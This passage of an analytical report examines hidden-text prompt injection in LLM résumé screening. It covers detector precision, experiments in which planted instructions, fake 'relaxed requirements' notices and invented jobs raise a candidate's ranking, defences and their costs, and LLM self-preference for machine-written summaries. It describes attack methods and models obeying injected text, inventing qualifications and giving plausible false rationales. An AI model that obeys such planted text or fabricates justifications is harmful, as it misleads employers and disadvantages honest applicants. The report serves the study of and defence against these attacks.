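| Image comparison only | 85 | 85 | 41 |
| Neither | 61,151 | 100 | 0 |

If 60% of the 276 résumés in the second row are genuine cases, about 683 of the rule-based detector's 793 flags were correct, a precision of 86.1%, as were 558 of the image comparison's 602, or 92.7%. The rule-based detector's false flags were typically for decorative text in the background colour, fragments of watermarks left by conversion software, and unusual headers and footers. The image comparison's were often cases where the model classified plainly visible text as hidden.

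At 86% precision, about 110 honest résumés are still flagged, or 0.18% of the honest ones. The same error rate would mean roughly 540,000 false flags a year at Greenhouse, a hiring platform that processes some 300 million applications annually. An employer could reduce false flags by acting only when both detectors agree, since all 100 of the cases checked in that group were genuine. But it would then miss about 207 (29%) of the 724 genuine cases that the two detectors found between them.

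Even a correct flag does not prove that the applicant meant to cheat. Some applicants may have used a template without knowing it contained hidden text, as one of the study's authors told Kingery. Recruiters or services that send out résumés may also add the text themselves, according to Max Leaming, head of data science at the staffing company ManpowerGroup, in *Can AI ‘prompt-injections’ actually help you land a job interview?* (Dodds, 2025). The study calls every flagged résumé "malicious", a stronger claim than its evidence supports.

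### Why general detectors failed

Companies already use general-purpose detectors of prompt injection. Zhang and colleagues tested three on 10,000 résumés, 100 of which contained hidden text. The counts below are calculated from the precision and recall they report.

| Detector | Hidden-text résumés found (of 100) | Honest résumés flagged (of 9,900) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor | 7 | 5 | 58.3% |
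| PromptGuard | 5 | 6 | 45.5% |
| DataSentinel | 87 | about 9,600 | 0.9% |

DataSentinel had a recall of 87% because it flagged nearly every résumé. An employer that rejected the résumés it flagged would have almost no applicants left. Its precision was slightly below the 1% expected from picking résumés at random.

PromptArmor and PromptGuard had the opposite problem because they are designed to detect instructions, and most hidden text in résumés contains none. A list of programming tools is normal in a résumé, and a detector that receives only the extracted text cannot identify a list that was written in white on a white background. Short injected passages are also easy to miss in long documents. The study's own detectors do better because they use the appearance of the page.

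The comparison favours those detectors, however, because the 100 positive examples were résumés that both had flagged, so neither could have missed any. The test shows that the general tools are unsuitable for this job, but it doesn't show how far the new ones outperform them on harder cases.

### Whether 1% is a lower bound

Zhang and colleagues call their estimate a "conservative lower bound" because a detector can miss hidden text. It can also flag files that contain none, which pushes the estimate up. If about 14% of the 2,030 flags are wrong, about 1,750 genuine cases remain, or 0.9% of all the résumés. This assumes that the detector was equally precise on the older tracking-system files, where the researchers did no comparable check.

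The check for missed cases found no hidden text, but it covered a random sample of only 100 of the 61,151 unflagged résumés. If a share *m* of the unflagged résumés contained hidden text, the chance of finding none in the sample would be (1 − *m*)¹⁰⁰, which is about 5% for *m* = 3%. The detectors could therefore have missed hidden text in up to about 3% of the unflagged résumés, or about 1,800, which is far more than the 724 cases they found.

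Among the résumés that both detectors processed, the true rate could then be anywhere from about 1.2% to about 4%. The rule-based detector flagged 1.28%, but the true rate is at least that high only if both detectors missed at least 69 cases, or about one in every 880 unflagged files. They may well have, but a sample of 100 is too small to show it. Checking several thousand randomly chosen unflagged résumés would narrow the range considerably, though someone would have to compare each page with its extracted text.

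Both detectors also start from the PDF's text, so they would probably miss anything hidden elsewhere in the file. One applicant hid more than 120 lines of code in the data of a headshot photo, according to The Star's *Recruiters use AI to scan resumes. Applicants are trying to trick it* (2025), a reprint of the New York Times report.

### Other estimates

Greenhouse estimated that 1% of the résumés it reviewed in the first half of 2025 contained a trick, close to the hireEZ figure. ManpowerGroup told the New York Times that it found hidden text in about 100,000 résumés a year, or roughly 10% of those it scanned with AI. Leaming later told Dodds that the 10% applied to the company's new AI system, and that the share of all ManpowerGroup's résumés was probably a "single digit percentage". Neither company seems to have published its method or an error rate.

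Expats.cz's *Job seekers in Czechia are hiding secret AI prompts in their CVs* (2026) later misreported the 10% figure as the share of all AI-screened résumés submitted in the United States, but the figure describes part of one company's intake.

Surveying applicants gives a far higher number. *41% of Job Seekers Are Hiding Secret Text in Their Resumes*, a careers blog post from The Interview Guys, takes its headline from a Greenhouse survey of American job seekers. The two kinds of figure aren't directly comparable, because the 41% would include someone who tried the trick once, while a detector counts individual résumés. But if 41% of job seekers regularly hid text, detectors would have to be missing nearly all of it, because even the upper end of the range from the hireEZ data is only about 4%. Greenhouse also sells tools for catching these tricks. The detection figures are the better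 guide to how many manipulated files an employer will receive.

### Reported cases and recruiters' responses

Zhang and colleagues did not measure whether hiding text helped anyone. Their records contain no hiring decisions, and they chose not to test attacks on working systems because that could have harmed applicants. Neil Gong, a co-author, told Kingery that a few years ago these attacks "would have been completely effective", but the study provides no evidence for or against this. The anecdotes below cannot establish whether hiding text works either.

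The most striking account comes from a recent graduate who spoke anonymously to the New York Times. She got one interview from about 60 applications with her normal résumé, then six from about 30 after adding hidden prompts, and one employer hired her. If the two résumés were equally likely to get interviews, chance would produce a difference that large only about once in 200 attempts. But many people have tried the trick, and those who succeed are the most likely to talk about it. She also sent the second batch later and to different employers. Experiments such as those in *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models* (Baxi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) can hold such factors constant.

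Some of these reports may also repeat a single story. In August 2026, Ohio Employer Law Blog's *If you don’t know about prompt injection yet, you need to* (2026) described a recent Reddit post by an applicant who had got nowhere for months, added hidden instructions and soon had three interviews. The author, an employment lawyer, doubted that anyone could know whether the instructions were responsible. In October 2025, Built In's *Your AI Resume Hacks Probably Won’t Fool Hiring Algorithms* had already described a Reddit user who used the same hidden sentence and got three interviews after three months without success. That sentence also appears among the examples from the hireEZ résumés, so applicants are probably copying one another's wording from social media.

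Employers reported several cases of hidden text in 2026. The head of InnoCaption, a captioning company, found about 1,500 characters of white text in an application for a legal and compliance job, according to People Matters. Recruiters at Applifting, a software company in Prague, found a hidden instruction when they reformatted a CV, according to Expats.cz. MATR's *The Invisible Font Résumé Hack Is Breaking AI Job Screeners* (2026) introduces a recruiter's column about a hiring manager who found instructions in white 2.25-point type. The first rule of the hireEZ detector would have flagged that text for its size alone.

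Recruiters disagree about what to do with applicants who hide text. Natalie Park, who recruits for the e-commerce company Commercetools, told the New York Times that she finds hidden text almost every week and rejects the candidates. Louis Taylor, a British recruiter, said that some managers see the trick as a stroke of genius. He phoned one applicant who had used it, but that applicant did not get the job. The recruiter in the column that MATR introduces does not blame candidates, because the hiring system rewards people who know how to talk to machines. Applifting's HR director encourages applicants to use AI to write a CV but calls gaming the screening software "something different".

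They also doubt that it works. Mike Peditto, a recruiting consultant, told Dodds that he could not think of a legitimate tracking system it would work on, and that most systems show recruiters all the text anyway. Leaming said the odds of success had been "okay" two years earlier but were now "incredibly slim". His company sells recruitment services, so it has reason to discourage applicants from trying. It also admits to some failures, including an instruction to rank a candidate called Adrian first, which its staff discovered only afterwards.

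A recruiter can find some hidden text without special software. Taylor found his example by turning all the résumé's text black. An employer that screens thousands of files needs an automatic check, and the law firm Mintz (2026) advises employers to ask suppliers how they detect hidden text, including text embedded in images. If a check finds hidden text, the Ohio lawyer recommends stopping the affected process, keeping the file and the logs, and working out whether the text changed what the AI recommended.

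## Does hidden text raise a candidate's ranking?

Experiments show that hidden text can raise a candidate's ranking. The effect ranges from almost none to nearly the maximum possible, depending on the model, the text and the other applicants.

### One added sentence among ten résumés

Baxi and colleagues asked two LLMs, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-4o-mini, to rank ten invented résumés for a real job as an IT support specialist. They shuffled the résumés in every round and allowed no ties. They then added one of two sentences to one résumé and compared its new rank with its old one. The "descriptive" sentence described the candidate as exceptionally well qualified. The "instructive" sentence was an instruction to the model to treat the candidate as better than all the others, whatever the résumé contained. Neither sentence mentioned any skill or experience.

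The researchers calculated two measures over 100 rounds. For a single round,

rank gain = rank without the sentence − rank with the sentence.

A résumé that moves from eighth place to third has a gain of 5, and one that drops has a negative gain. The success rate is the share of rounds in which the gain is above zero, so a rise of one place counts as much as a rise of nine.

In the first test, all ten candidates were equally good. Their average rank is 5.5, so a sentence that always moved a résumé to first place would raise it by 4.5 places on average. The résumé would rise in 90% of rounds, because in the other 10% it would already rank first.

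| | Descriptive sentence | Instructive sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Largest possible effect | 4.5 places, 90% success | 4.5 places, 90% success |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.16 places, 86.2% | 4.09 places, 85.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.64 places, 7.4% | 2.36 places, 59.7% |

On DeepSeek, either sentence brought the résumé's average rank close to first place. With the descriptive sentence, the résumé ranked 1.34 on average out of ten. It must therefore have reached the top three in at least 88% of rounds, compared with 30% by chance, so an employer that interviewed the top three would have met this candidate at least that often.

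One of the GPT-4o-mini figures may be wrong. If the overall gain was 0.64 places and only 7.4% of rounds brought any gain, those rounds must have gained at least 8.6 places on average. Nearly all of them would have moved a candidate from last place to first, which seems unlikely among equal candidates. The paper's appendix also mislabels two simple differences between groups as t-statistics.

### When candidates differ in quality

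Equally qualified candidates are the easiest case for an attacker, because the model has little else to separate them. In the second test, five candidates had ten years of experience and five had five years, the minimum in the advert. Baxi and colleagues conclude that differences in quality make the attack less effective on average, though a weaker candidate can "occasionally" outrank a stronger one.

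Their results support this conclusion for the descriptive sentence but not for the instructive one on DeepSeek. If a model normally ranks the five stronger candidates first, their average rank is 3 and the weaker candidates' average rank is 8. A stronger candidate can then gain at most 2 places on average, and a weaker one at most 7. These limits average 4.5, the same as the limit in the equal pool, so the last column below can be compared with the first.

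| Model and sentence | Equal pool | Stronger candidates | Weaker candidates | Mean of the two groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2, descriptive | 4.16 | 1.46 | 3.04 | 2.25 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, instructive | 4.09 | 1.96 | 6.50 | 4.23 |
| GPT-4o-mini, descriptive | 0.64 | 0.11 | −0.04 | 0.03 |
| GPT-4o-mini, instructive | 2.36 | 1.03 | 2.64 | 1.83 |

On DeepSeek, the instructive sentence worked slightly better in the mixed pool than in the equal one. Stronger candidates gained little only because they had little room to rise. Weaker candidates gained 6.5 places, which puts them at an average rank of about 1.5, ahead of nearly everyone with twice their experience. They would have reached the top three at least 83% of the time, which they would almost never have done without the sentence.

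The descriptive sentence was less reliable for the weaker candidates. On DeepSeek it usually did nothing, helping them in only 41% of rounds, but when it worked it moved the résumé almost to the top. The average gain across all rounds was 3.04 places, so the gain in successful rounds must have averaged at least 7.4 places.

### When several applicants try it

Baxi and colleagues also added the sentence to two or more résumés in the same pool. On DeepSeek, the rank gain and success rate fell steadily as more candidates used it, and the success rate approached zero once about eight of the ten did. The effect of the instructive sentence declined similarly on GPT-4o-mini.

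Simple arithmetic explains much of the decline. Suppose that the sentence always lifts its users above everyone else, in random order. If *k* of ten equal candidates use it, they share ranks 1 to *k*, and their average gain is

5.5 − (*k* + 1)/2 = (10 − *k*)/2.

Hidden text raises a candidate by 4.5 places when one candidate uses it, 2.5 when five do and zero when ten do, because they can't all be at the top of the list.

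Each applicant may still have a reason to use the sentence. If *k* others use it, an applicant who does not will share ranks *k* + 1 to 10, with an average of (*k* + 11)/2. An applicant who does will share ranks 1 to *k* + 1, with an average of (*k* + 2)/2. Using the sentence therefore improves an applicant's average rank by 4.5 places, whatever the value of *k*. For example, if all nine others use it, the remaining applicant comes last without it and has an average rank of 5.5 with it. All ten may end up using the sentence even though this leaves them, on average, where they started.

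Baxi and colleagues compare every result with the ranking in which nobody uses the sentence, so their figures don't directly measure this incentive. The simple model also overestimates success with eight users. It predicts that more than half would still rank above their original position, but the success rate in the experiment was close to zero. The sentence probably had less influence on DeepSeek once most résumés contained it, which would also weaken the incentive. The researchers tested every possible combination of users, so their data could show how much each additional user gains.

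Real applicant pools are far from that point. If about 1% of résumés contain hidden text, an applicant in a pool of ten has a 91% chance that none of the other nine uses it. The results for a single user therefore better indicate what an applicant could gain now.

### Real profiles and a three-level verdict

Mu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *AI Security Beyond Core Domains*, used more realistic material, collecting 1,000 LinkedIn profiles and 1,000 job adverts from 14 fields. They paired each profile with jobs that person might plausibly apply for. Nine LLMs, some of them at two settings, then judged whether a candidate was not a match, a potential match or a strong match. An attack succeeded if it raised the verdict by at least one level. The paper reports a sample of 150 pairs, but one of its analyses covers 463, which would fit 150 jobs with about three candidates each.

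The researchers tested four kinds of added text:

- a one-line instruction to treat the candidate as a strong match
- a repeated list of keywords from the job advert
- an invented previous job that used those keywords
- a notice that the employer had relaxed the job's requirements

The table gives the success rates for eight of the twelve combinations of model and setting. "Reasoning" is the text a model generates to work through a problem before it answers.

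| Model | Instruction | Keywords | Invented job | Relaxed requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 82.6% | 82.4% | 99.6% | 99.5% |
| GPT-5 Mini, minimal reasoning | 92.3% | 93.7% | 97.1% | 95.9% |
| GPT-5 Mini, high reasoning | 20.6% | 9.1% | 16.6% | 38.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 12.6% | 6.6% | 40.0% | 97.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 39.0% | 13.5% | 28.9% | 33.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.1% | 8.3% | 19.2% | 50.8% |
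| Qwen3 8B, no reasoning | 32.5% | 22.5% | 46.2% | 81.2% |
| Qwen3 8B, reasoning | 23.3% | 14.3% | 32.8% | 67.7% |

An instruction raised GPT-4o-mini's verdict only 12.6% of the time, but in the ranking experiment an instruction improved a candidate's position in 59.7% of rounds among similar candidates. The experiments used different wording and résumés, but the difference in task may also explain part of the gap. A small change in the model's preference can reorder ten similar candidates, while a three-level verdict changes only when a candidate crosses a threshold. Screening may therefore be easier to manipulate when a model ranks applicants than when the same model sorts them into broad groups.

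Mu and colleagues also tested each attack in four places: the beginning and end of the profile's "About" section, the end of the résumé, and fields such as the candidate's name or current job title. The name and title fields were the most effective in six of the twelve combinations, the end of the résumé in four, and the beginning of the "About" section in two. In their discussion, however, they write that the end of the résumé was consistently the most effective place.

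### Why relaxing the requirements worked so well

The notice about relaxed requirements was the most effective attack in nine of the twelve combinations. It changes the standard the model applies rather than the candidate's record. A junior applicant's claim to have ten years of experience may contradict the rest of the résumé, but the same applicant is a good match for a job that now needs no experience. The job advert and the résumé reach the model in the same prompt, so a false update to the advert can look like part of the employer's instructions.

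However, the notice was much longer than the one-line instruction, repeated its message in several forms and included direct orders to classify every candidate as a strong match. Its success could come from the false requirements, the repetition, the orders or some combination. A fair test would make every attack the same length and leave the orders out of the notice.

The attack also raised the ratings of clearly unsuitable candidates. Three people with experience of hiring for software and machine learning jobs judged 61 of the pairs, and all three rejected the candidate in 19 of them. Without an attack, the models rated 5.3% of those candidates as a potential or strong match. The share rose to 42.2% with an attack, averaged over all models and attacks.

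### Does reasoning protect a model?

On GPT-5 Mini, the attacks' average success rate fell from about 95% at minimal reasoning to about 21% at high reasoning, which suggests that more reasoning helps a model resist them. The other models that Mu and colleagues tested at two reasoning settings improved much less. Averaged over the four attacks, reasoning reduced the success rate from 46% to 35% on Qwen3 8B. On GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, more reasoning reduced it only from 30% to 29%, and the invented-job attack succeeded more often at the high setting.

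The GPT-5 results at minimal reasoning are also hard to explain. Even a list of keywords succeeded 82% to 94% of the time, compared with 7% to 23% on every other model or setting. Mu and colleagues suspect the cause is OpenAI's safety training, which rewards helpful answers as long as they are harmless. But training cannot be the whole explanation, because GPT-5 Mini presumably had the same training at both reasoning settings.

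Success rates may differ between models partly because some judged candidates more strictly before the attack. A candidate already rated a strong match cannot rise, but still counts in the total. The attack's 99.6% success rate on GPT-5 was possible only if GPT-5 had rated almost nobody a strong match beforehand. A small version of DeepSeek's R1 model had rated 34% of candidates a strong match, so no attack on it could have succeeded more than 66% of the time. The models' success rates are therefore not strictly comparable.

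Reasoning can also make a successful attack harder to notice. In *Trojan Horses in Recruiting*, Wirth (2026) gave three invented CVs for a data science job in Mannheim to a standard and a reasoning version of Qwen3 30B. Both versions recommended the best candidate, who had a PhD in computational linguistics. Wirth then hid an instruction in the CV of the weakest candidate, whose only work experience was as a supermarket cashier, and both versions recommended him instead.

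The standard version added Python experience that was not on the cashier's CV, which a recruiter could easily check. The reasoning version produced the argument that he would fit in best because he was a native German speaker. This argument relied on a fact and sounded like a matter of judgment. In a second attack, Wirth made the instruction more complicated and partly illogical. The reasoning version's letter then contained the statement that one of the candidate's weaknesses had been "reframed as" a strength, which a careful reader would have noticed. These few examples come from one family of models, so they show how reasoning can fail but not how often.

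### A defence and its price

Mu and colleagues tested two defences. The simpler one adds a sentence to the prompt instructing the model to reject any candidate who tries to cheat. The other, which they call Foreign Instruction Detection through Separation (FIDS), trains the model to detect instructions that do not belong in the material it is processing.

To build the training examples for FIDS, the researchers took 10,000 requests from a general collection of conversations. They inserted an instruction from one request into the text that accompanied another, and trained the model to flag the inserted instruction instead of following it. The inserted instructions were harmless, so the model had to learn to recognize them as out of place rather than malicious. None of the examples involved a résumé. The training adjusted a small set of added parameters and left the original model unchanged,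 so it takes fairly little compute but requires access to the model's weights.

| Defence | Average attack success | Unmanipulated candidates accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.2% | 46.2% |
| Warning in the prompt | 32.1% | 33.7% |
| FIDS | 26.8% | 35.9% |
| Both | 16.0% | 26.8% |

Together, the defences cut the attack success rate by 26.3 percentage points. They also cut the share of unmanipulated candidates the model rated a potential or strong match by 19.4 points, a relative drop of about two in five. A model that rejects more candidates will block more attacks even if it doesn't detect them, so part of the measured protection may be general strictness.

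The trade-off looks even worse when attacks are rare. If 100 of 10,000 applicants manipulated their résumés, with the same mix of attacks as in the experiment, the combined defence would stop about 26 of them from getting a better verdict. It would also reduce the number of honest applicants accepted by about 1,900, more than 70 for every attack it stopped.

The warning barely reduced the success rate of the notice about relaxed requirements, from 80.9% to 80.7%. FIDS reduced it to 54.6%, and the two defences together reduced it to 41.1%. FIDS did little against hidden keywords, which contain no instruction for it to detect.

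The paper does not name the model behind these results, but it was almost certainly Qwen3 8B without reasoning. That model accepted 46.2% of candidates, exactly matching the starting figure in the table, and attacks on it had similar success rates. It also rated 19% of candidates as a strong match, so at most 81% could rise, and the notice raised nearly all of them. How much the warning harms honest candidates on larger models is unknown. It protected GPT-4o-mini much better, reducing the average attack success rate from 39% to 12%, but the paper does not report its effect on that model's honest candidates.

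Mu and colleagues describe the drop in accepted candidates as an increase in false rejections, but they had no independent record of who deserved acceptance and compared the model's decisions with its own earlier ones. Some of the new rejections may have been correct. The three human judges agreed in 25 cases on whether a candidate was a match, and said yes in only 6, which suggests that Qwen3 may have accepted too many candidates to begin with. To check this, an employer would need résumés that qualified people had already judged.

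Human judgments would not give a firm answer, because people also disagree. The three judges agreed on match or no match in 41% of cases. Their agreement on the three-level verdict had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.12, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. Three of the models agreed slightly less, with a kappa of 0.08, and gave the same verdict on only 21% of 463 pairs. The small DeepSeek model accepted 80% of candidates, Qwen3 46% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 20%. For an honest applicant, the employer's choice of model could matter more than any of these attacks or defences.

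### What laboratory tests leave out

Most of these models are old by late-2026 standards. The most recent test, by Roy and colleagues, covers four open models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax-M3. Compliance with requests embedded in résumés fell from about 96% to below 6% when the prompt separated résumé text from instructions and specified who could change the rules. No published résumé tests appear to cover the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

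The figures in *ResumeShield*, another recent paper, reveal little about real models. It reports that attacks succeeded every time against an unprotected screener and never against a protected one. But the screener is a simple program that always follows instructions outside a marked area and always ignores those inside it, so the 100% and 0% follow from that rule. The paper warns against reading them as predictions for a deployed system.

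The experiments on real models also skip the step of extracting text from a file. Baxi and colleagues put their sentences into plain text, so nothing was hidden. Mu and colleagues hid most of their text with web-page code, but the models received that code too, including labels that described the content as hidden. A PDF extractor would normally drop that code, which could make a real attack harder for the model to recognise. However, sorting the text into fields might remove the attack.

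Many employers also filter or rank applications by keyword, but neither experiment tested this. Keywords were among the weakest attacks on LLMs in the laboratory, but the skills lists that Zhang and colleagues often found in real résumés might work much better on a program that counts matching terms.

The size of the pool could also matter. Baxi and colleagues put all ten résumés into one prompt, where an instruction to rank one candidate above the rest makes sense. A system that scores hundreds of applicants separately would not show the model the other résumés, so the same instruction might have a different effect.

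A higher ranking only brings a candidate to a recruiter's attention, and neither experiment included a recruiter's decision. The weaker candidates in the ranking test all met the minimum requirement, so a recruiter who opened their files would find nothing false and might well interview them. A candidate who rose because of an invented job in hidden text would have more difficulty, since the recruiter would not see that job on the page.

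## Can wording alone change who is shortlisted?

An applicant can influence an LLM screener without hidden text. In experiments, the same candidate can win or lose a comparison depending on which person or AI model wrote the résumé.

### A preference for machine-written summaries

*AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) used 2,245 résumés that job seekers in 24 occupations had written before LLMs were in wide use. The researchers removed the short summary at the top of each résumé and had an LLM write a new one of 30 to 80 words from the rest of the text. The same LLM then compared the original and new summaries, in random order, and picked the stronger candidate. For this comparison, it was not given the rest of the résumé or a job advert.

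The researchers define self-preference as the share of pairs in which the model picks its own text, minus the share in which it picks the other text. One summary wins every pair, so if a model picks its own text with probability *p*, the self-preference is

*p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1.

A score of 0% means no preference, and 82% means that the model picks its own summary in 91 of every 100 pairs.

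Eight of the nine models favoured their own summaries over the human ones, by 26% to 98%. Xu and colleagues then used a regression to control for some features of the writing, including length, tone, grammar and the summary's overlap with the rest of the résumé. The larger models still had a self-preference of 67% to 82%, with GPT-4o the highest. Mistral-7B's fell to 28%, and the smallest model, with one billion parameters, had none. These figures are from the fourth version of the paper and differ from those in earlier versions.

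### Were the rewrites simply better?

The regression can't rule out that the evaluating model was picking the better summary, because it controls for style but not for how many qualifications each summary mentions. In one of the paper's examples, the applicant's own summary describes a friendly attitude and a wish to work in customer service. GPT-4o's version adds a degree from Ohio State University, fluency in two languages and proficiency in Microsoft Office. All of that was elsewhere in the résumé, but the evaluator saw only the summaries. A recruiter who saw only the summaries might well pick GPT-4o's version too.

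A second version of the experiment deals with much of this problem, so it gives a better estimate of what wording alone can do. The LLMs polished the applicant's own summary, with instructions to keep every claim and add nothing. The paper's regression results imply self-preference of 49% for GPT-4o, down from 82%, and between 47% and 69% for the six models that had shown the strongest bias. Those six would still pick their own version in 73 to 84 of every 100 pairs.

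Xu and colleagues also paid 18 people online to judge some of the pairs without knowing who had written them. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA-3.3-70B consistently picked their own summaries, even when the human judges preferred the applicant's. The evidence is limited because each judge saw only 30 pairs, but it suggests that better writing does not fully explain the models' choices.

Much of the apparent "self-preference" may be a general preference for LLM-written text. The experiment did not test whether models also prefer a different LLM's summaries to human ones, so it cannot separate the two explanations. Preferences were much weaker when the models compared their own text with another LLM's. With style held constant, DeepSeek-V3 chose its own summaries over GPT-4o's in about 56% of pairs, while GPT-4o chose DeepSeek-V3's over its own in about 59%.

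A larger test, *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (2026), used nine models to judge cover letters written by eleven models. The judges broadly agreed on which models wrote the best letters, but they also favoured their own. The study attributes both patterns to stylistic cues that some models use heavily and that the judges reward or penalise, often unanimously.

### From pairs to shortlists

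To estimate the effect on hiring, Xu and colleagues simulated a shortlist. Each pool contained five candidates, and each candidate appeared twice, once with a human-written summary and once with a summary written by the model doing the screening. The model chose four of the ten entries, and the researchers repeated this 30 times for each of the 24 occupations. Without bias, each kind of summary would take two places on average. Model-written summaries were 23% to 60% more likely to reach the shortlist, with the largest gaps in business occupations such as sales and accounting.

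It is not entirely clear what "60% more likely" means in the paper. Taken literally, it gives machine-written summaries about 2.5 of the four places and human-written ones 1.5. But in the pairwise test, the same phrase describes a gap between two selection rates. A gap of 60 percentage points would give machine-written summaries 3.5 places and human-written ones 0.5. Also, half the summaries in the simulation are always machine-written. If every applicant used the same tool, nobody would gain from it.

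Xu and colleagues tried two ways to reduce the bias. One was an instruction to ignore whether a human or an AI had written the text. The other was a majority vote among the evaluator and two small models that showed little self-preference.

| Evaluator | Self-preference | With the instruction | With the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82% | 61% | 30% |
| LLaMA-3.3-70B | 79% | 30% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72% | 60% | 29% |

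The vote reduced bias by 60% to 71%, which makes it look like the better remedy, but most of that reduction could be achieved if the two small models voted at random. They would agree half the time and outvote the large model. The other half they would split, and the large model would decide. This would cut the bias by exactly half, along with any ability to pick the better candidate. The paper does not test whether the panel still recognises stronger applicants, which an employer would need to know before using it.

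### The same facts in a different form

*Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (Chen and Xiao, 2026) controlled the facts more tightly. It used 102 invented candidates for 17 occupations, with two qualified, two borderline and two underqualified for each. Every candidate had five résumés: an original in bullet points, a padded version, one in paragraphs, one with AI-polished prose, and one disordered in the way text extraction can cause. An automatic check rejected any version that lost a required fact or added an unsupported skill, and 505 of the 510 passed. Each model then scored the résumés one at a time against the job's requirements.

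The study reports two measures. Validity is the share of comparisons in which the better-qualified candidate gets the higher score. The flip rate is the share of decisions that change when both résumés move from the original form to another one. Suppose that Ana is better qualified than Ben, and a model gives them these invented scores:

| Form of both résumés | Ana | Ben | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
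| Bullet points | 80 | 70 | Ana (correct) |
| AI-polished prose | 78 | 84 | Ben (wrong) |

The model is right in one of two comparisons, so its validity is 0.5. Its decision changed the only time the form did, so its flip rate is 100%. Both numbers would be the same if the model had been wrong about the bullet points and right about the prose. A flip is therefore a sign of instability, but the new decision may be correct.

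The most accurate model, Llama-3.1-8B, had a validity of 0.781 and changed 29.6% of its decisions. The other models changed between 28.5% and 45.6% of theirs. Chen and Xiao describe these changes as reversals, but their formula also counts decisions that move to or from a tie. About a fifth of the pairs also consisted of candidates from the same tier, where neither order is wrong. The 29.6% is therefore not the share of cases in which a weaker candidate overtook a stronger one. On the other hand, both candidates always changed form together, whereas in a real pool a polished résumé may compete with a plain one, which could affect decisions more.

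Two simple keyword-matching programs changed only 4% to 5% of their decisions, but this does not justify going back to them. The rewrites were designed to keep most of the phrases that such programs count, so the programs were bound to look stable. The programs also picked the better candidate slightly less than half the time.

Chen and Xiao tested only open models with up to about eight billion parameters, and larger ones are more accurate. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) used real job adverts to generate pairs of résumés in which one candidate had one, two or three more relevant qualifications than the other. The ranges below cover résumés written by two LLMs.

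| Model | One qualification apart | Three apart |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87–93% correct | 99% |
| GPT-5 | 83–90% | 98–99% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50–59% | 86–97% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44–50% | 76–88% |

Most mistakes were refusals to choose. The typical model chose the weaker candidate in only 7% of its errors. Average accuracy was nine percentage points lower on real résumés from a Reddit forum.

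Castleman and colleagues also paired equally qualified candidates, for whom the correct answer was to choose neither. On software engineering jobs, GPT-5 declined to choose 98% of the time, but Gemma 3 12B only 37%. Some models justified a choice by citing "better formatting" when the formats were similar. These pairs differed in both wording and signals of race and gender, so the test can't show which influenced the models. When forced to choose, the models tended to pick white men least often, though GPT-5 showed almost no difference between groups.

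A shortlist with a fixed number of places forces the same kind of choice. Castleman and colleagues suspect that near-equal applicants are common for competitive jobs, so presentation could often decide who is shortlisted. Search tools that retrieve résumés may have a similar weakness. Seshadri, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Small Changes, Large Consequences* that these tools can be as sensitive to edits unrelated to demographics as to changes in an applicant's apparent race or gender.

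### What a well-written application still tells an employer

If wording sways a screener, it matters whether good wording is evidence of a good applicant. It used to be, according to *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025), a study of 2.7 million applications for coding jobs on Freelancer.com, an online marketplace for short contracts. Applicants there name a price and write a short proposal. A proposal that addressed the specific job took effort, and people who made that effort were more likely to complete the work. Economists call such a proposal a signal, meaning something that takes effort or money to produce and that capable people find more worthwhile to produce.

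Galdin and Silbert had an LLM grade how closely each proposal fitted the job. Before ChatGPT's release, a proposal that was one standard deviation better tailored had the same advantage as a bid $26 lower, on jobs where bids ran from $30 to $250. By the spring and summer of 2024, that advantage had shrunk to about $15. Tailoring no longer predicted whether a hired worker would complete the job. Among proposals written with the site's own AI tool, the better-tailored ones had taken less time to write.

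Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the months around that tool's launch in April 2023. The link between a tailored letter and a reply from the employer weakened by 52%, and the link with a job offer disappeared. Employers gave more weight to workers' reputation scores, whose link with replies rose by 22%. Tailoring lost 70% of its value in letters written with the tool and 36% in letters written without it. Employers could not see who had used the tool, so workers who wrote their own letters also lost some of the credit.

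The effect on hiring is less certain. Galdin and Silbert simulated a market in which proposals carry no information, and estimate that employers would hire the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. In 2024, however, employers still gave some weight to real proposals. Cui and colleagues found no detectable change in how many jobs employers filled, how many workers completed or what the jobs paid.

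The two results are compatible. Even the simulation predicts only 1.5% fewer hires, because the main change is in who gets the work. Cui and colleagues did not measure the ability of the people hired, and their data end five months after the launch. Both papers study a single website where employers can read reviews of a worker's past jobs. An employer hiring school leavers has much less information of this kind.

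The human employers on Freelancer.com adjusted within a month, but an LLM screener with a fixed prompt probably would not adjust by itself. It could keep rewarding polished writing after polish had stopped being good evidence about the applicant. This also weakens the defence that machine-written summaries win because they are better. Unless the job involves writing, a better summary from an LLM mostly reflects the LLM's ability, not the applicant's.

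### Who loses

Applicants who write their own résumés are the most clearly disadvantaged when an LLM screens them. Using the same model as the employer probably matters less than using any capable model, since the preferences between models were small and applicants rarely know which model the employer uses. However, in the cover-letter study, the judges systematically marked down letters from models that run on a user's own hardware, whatever their licence. An applicant who avoids commercial services because of cost or privacy could therefore be ranked lower.

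AI writing tools also help people whom the old system held back. On Freelancer.com, workers who had written the least tailored letters improved the most. But if employers turn to reputation instead of letters, newcomers may lose out because they don't have one yet.

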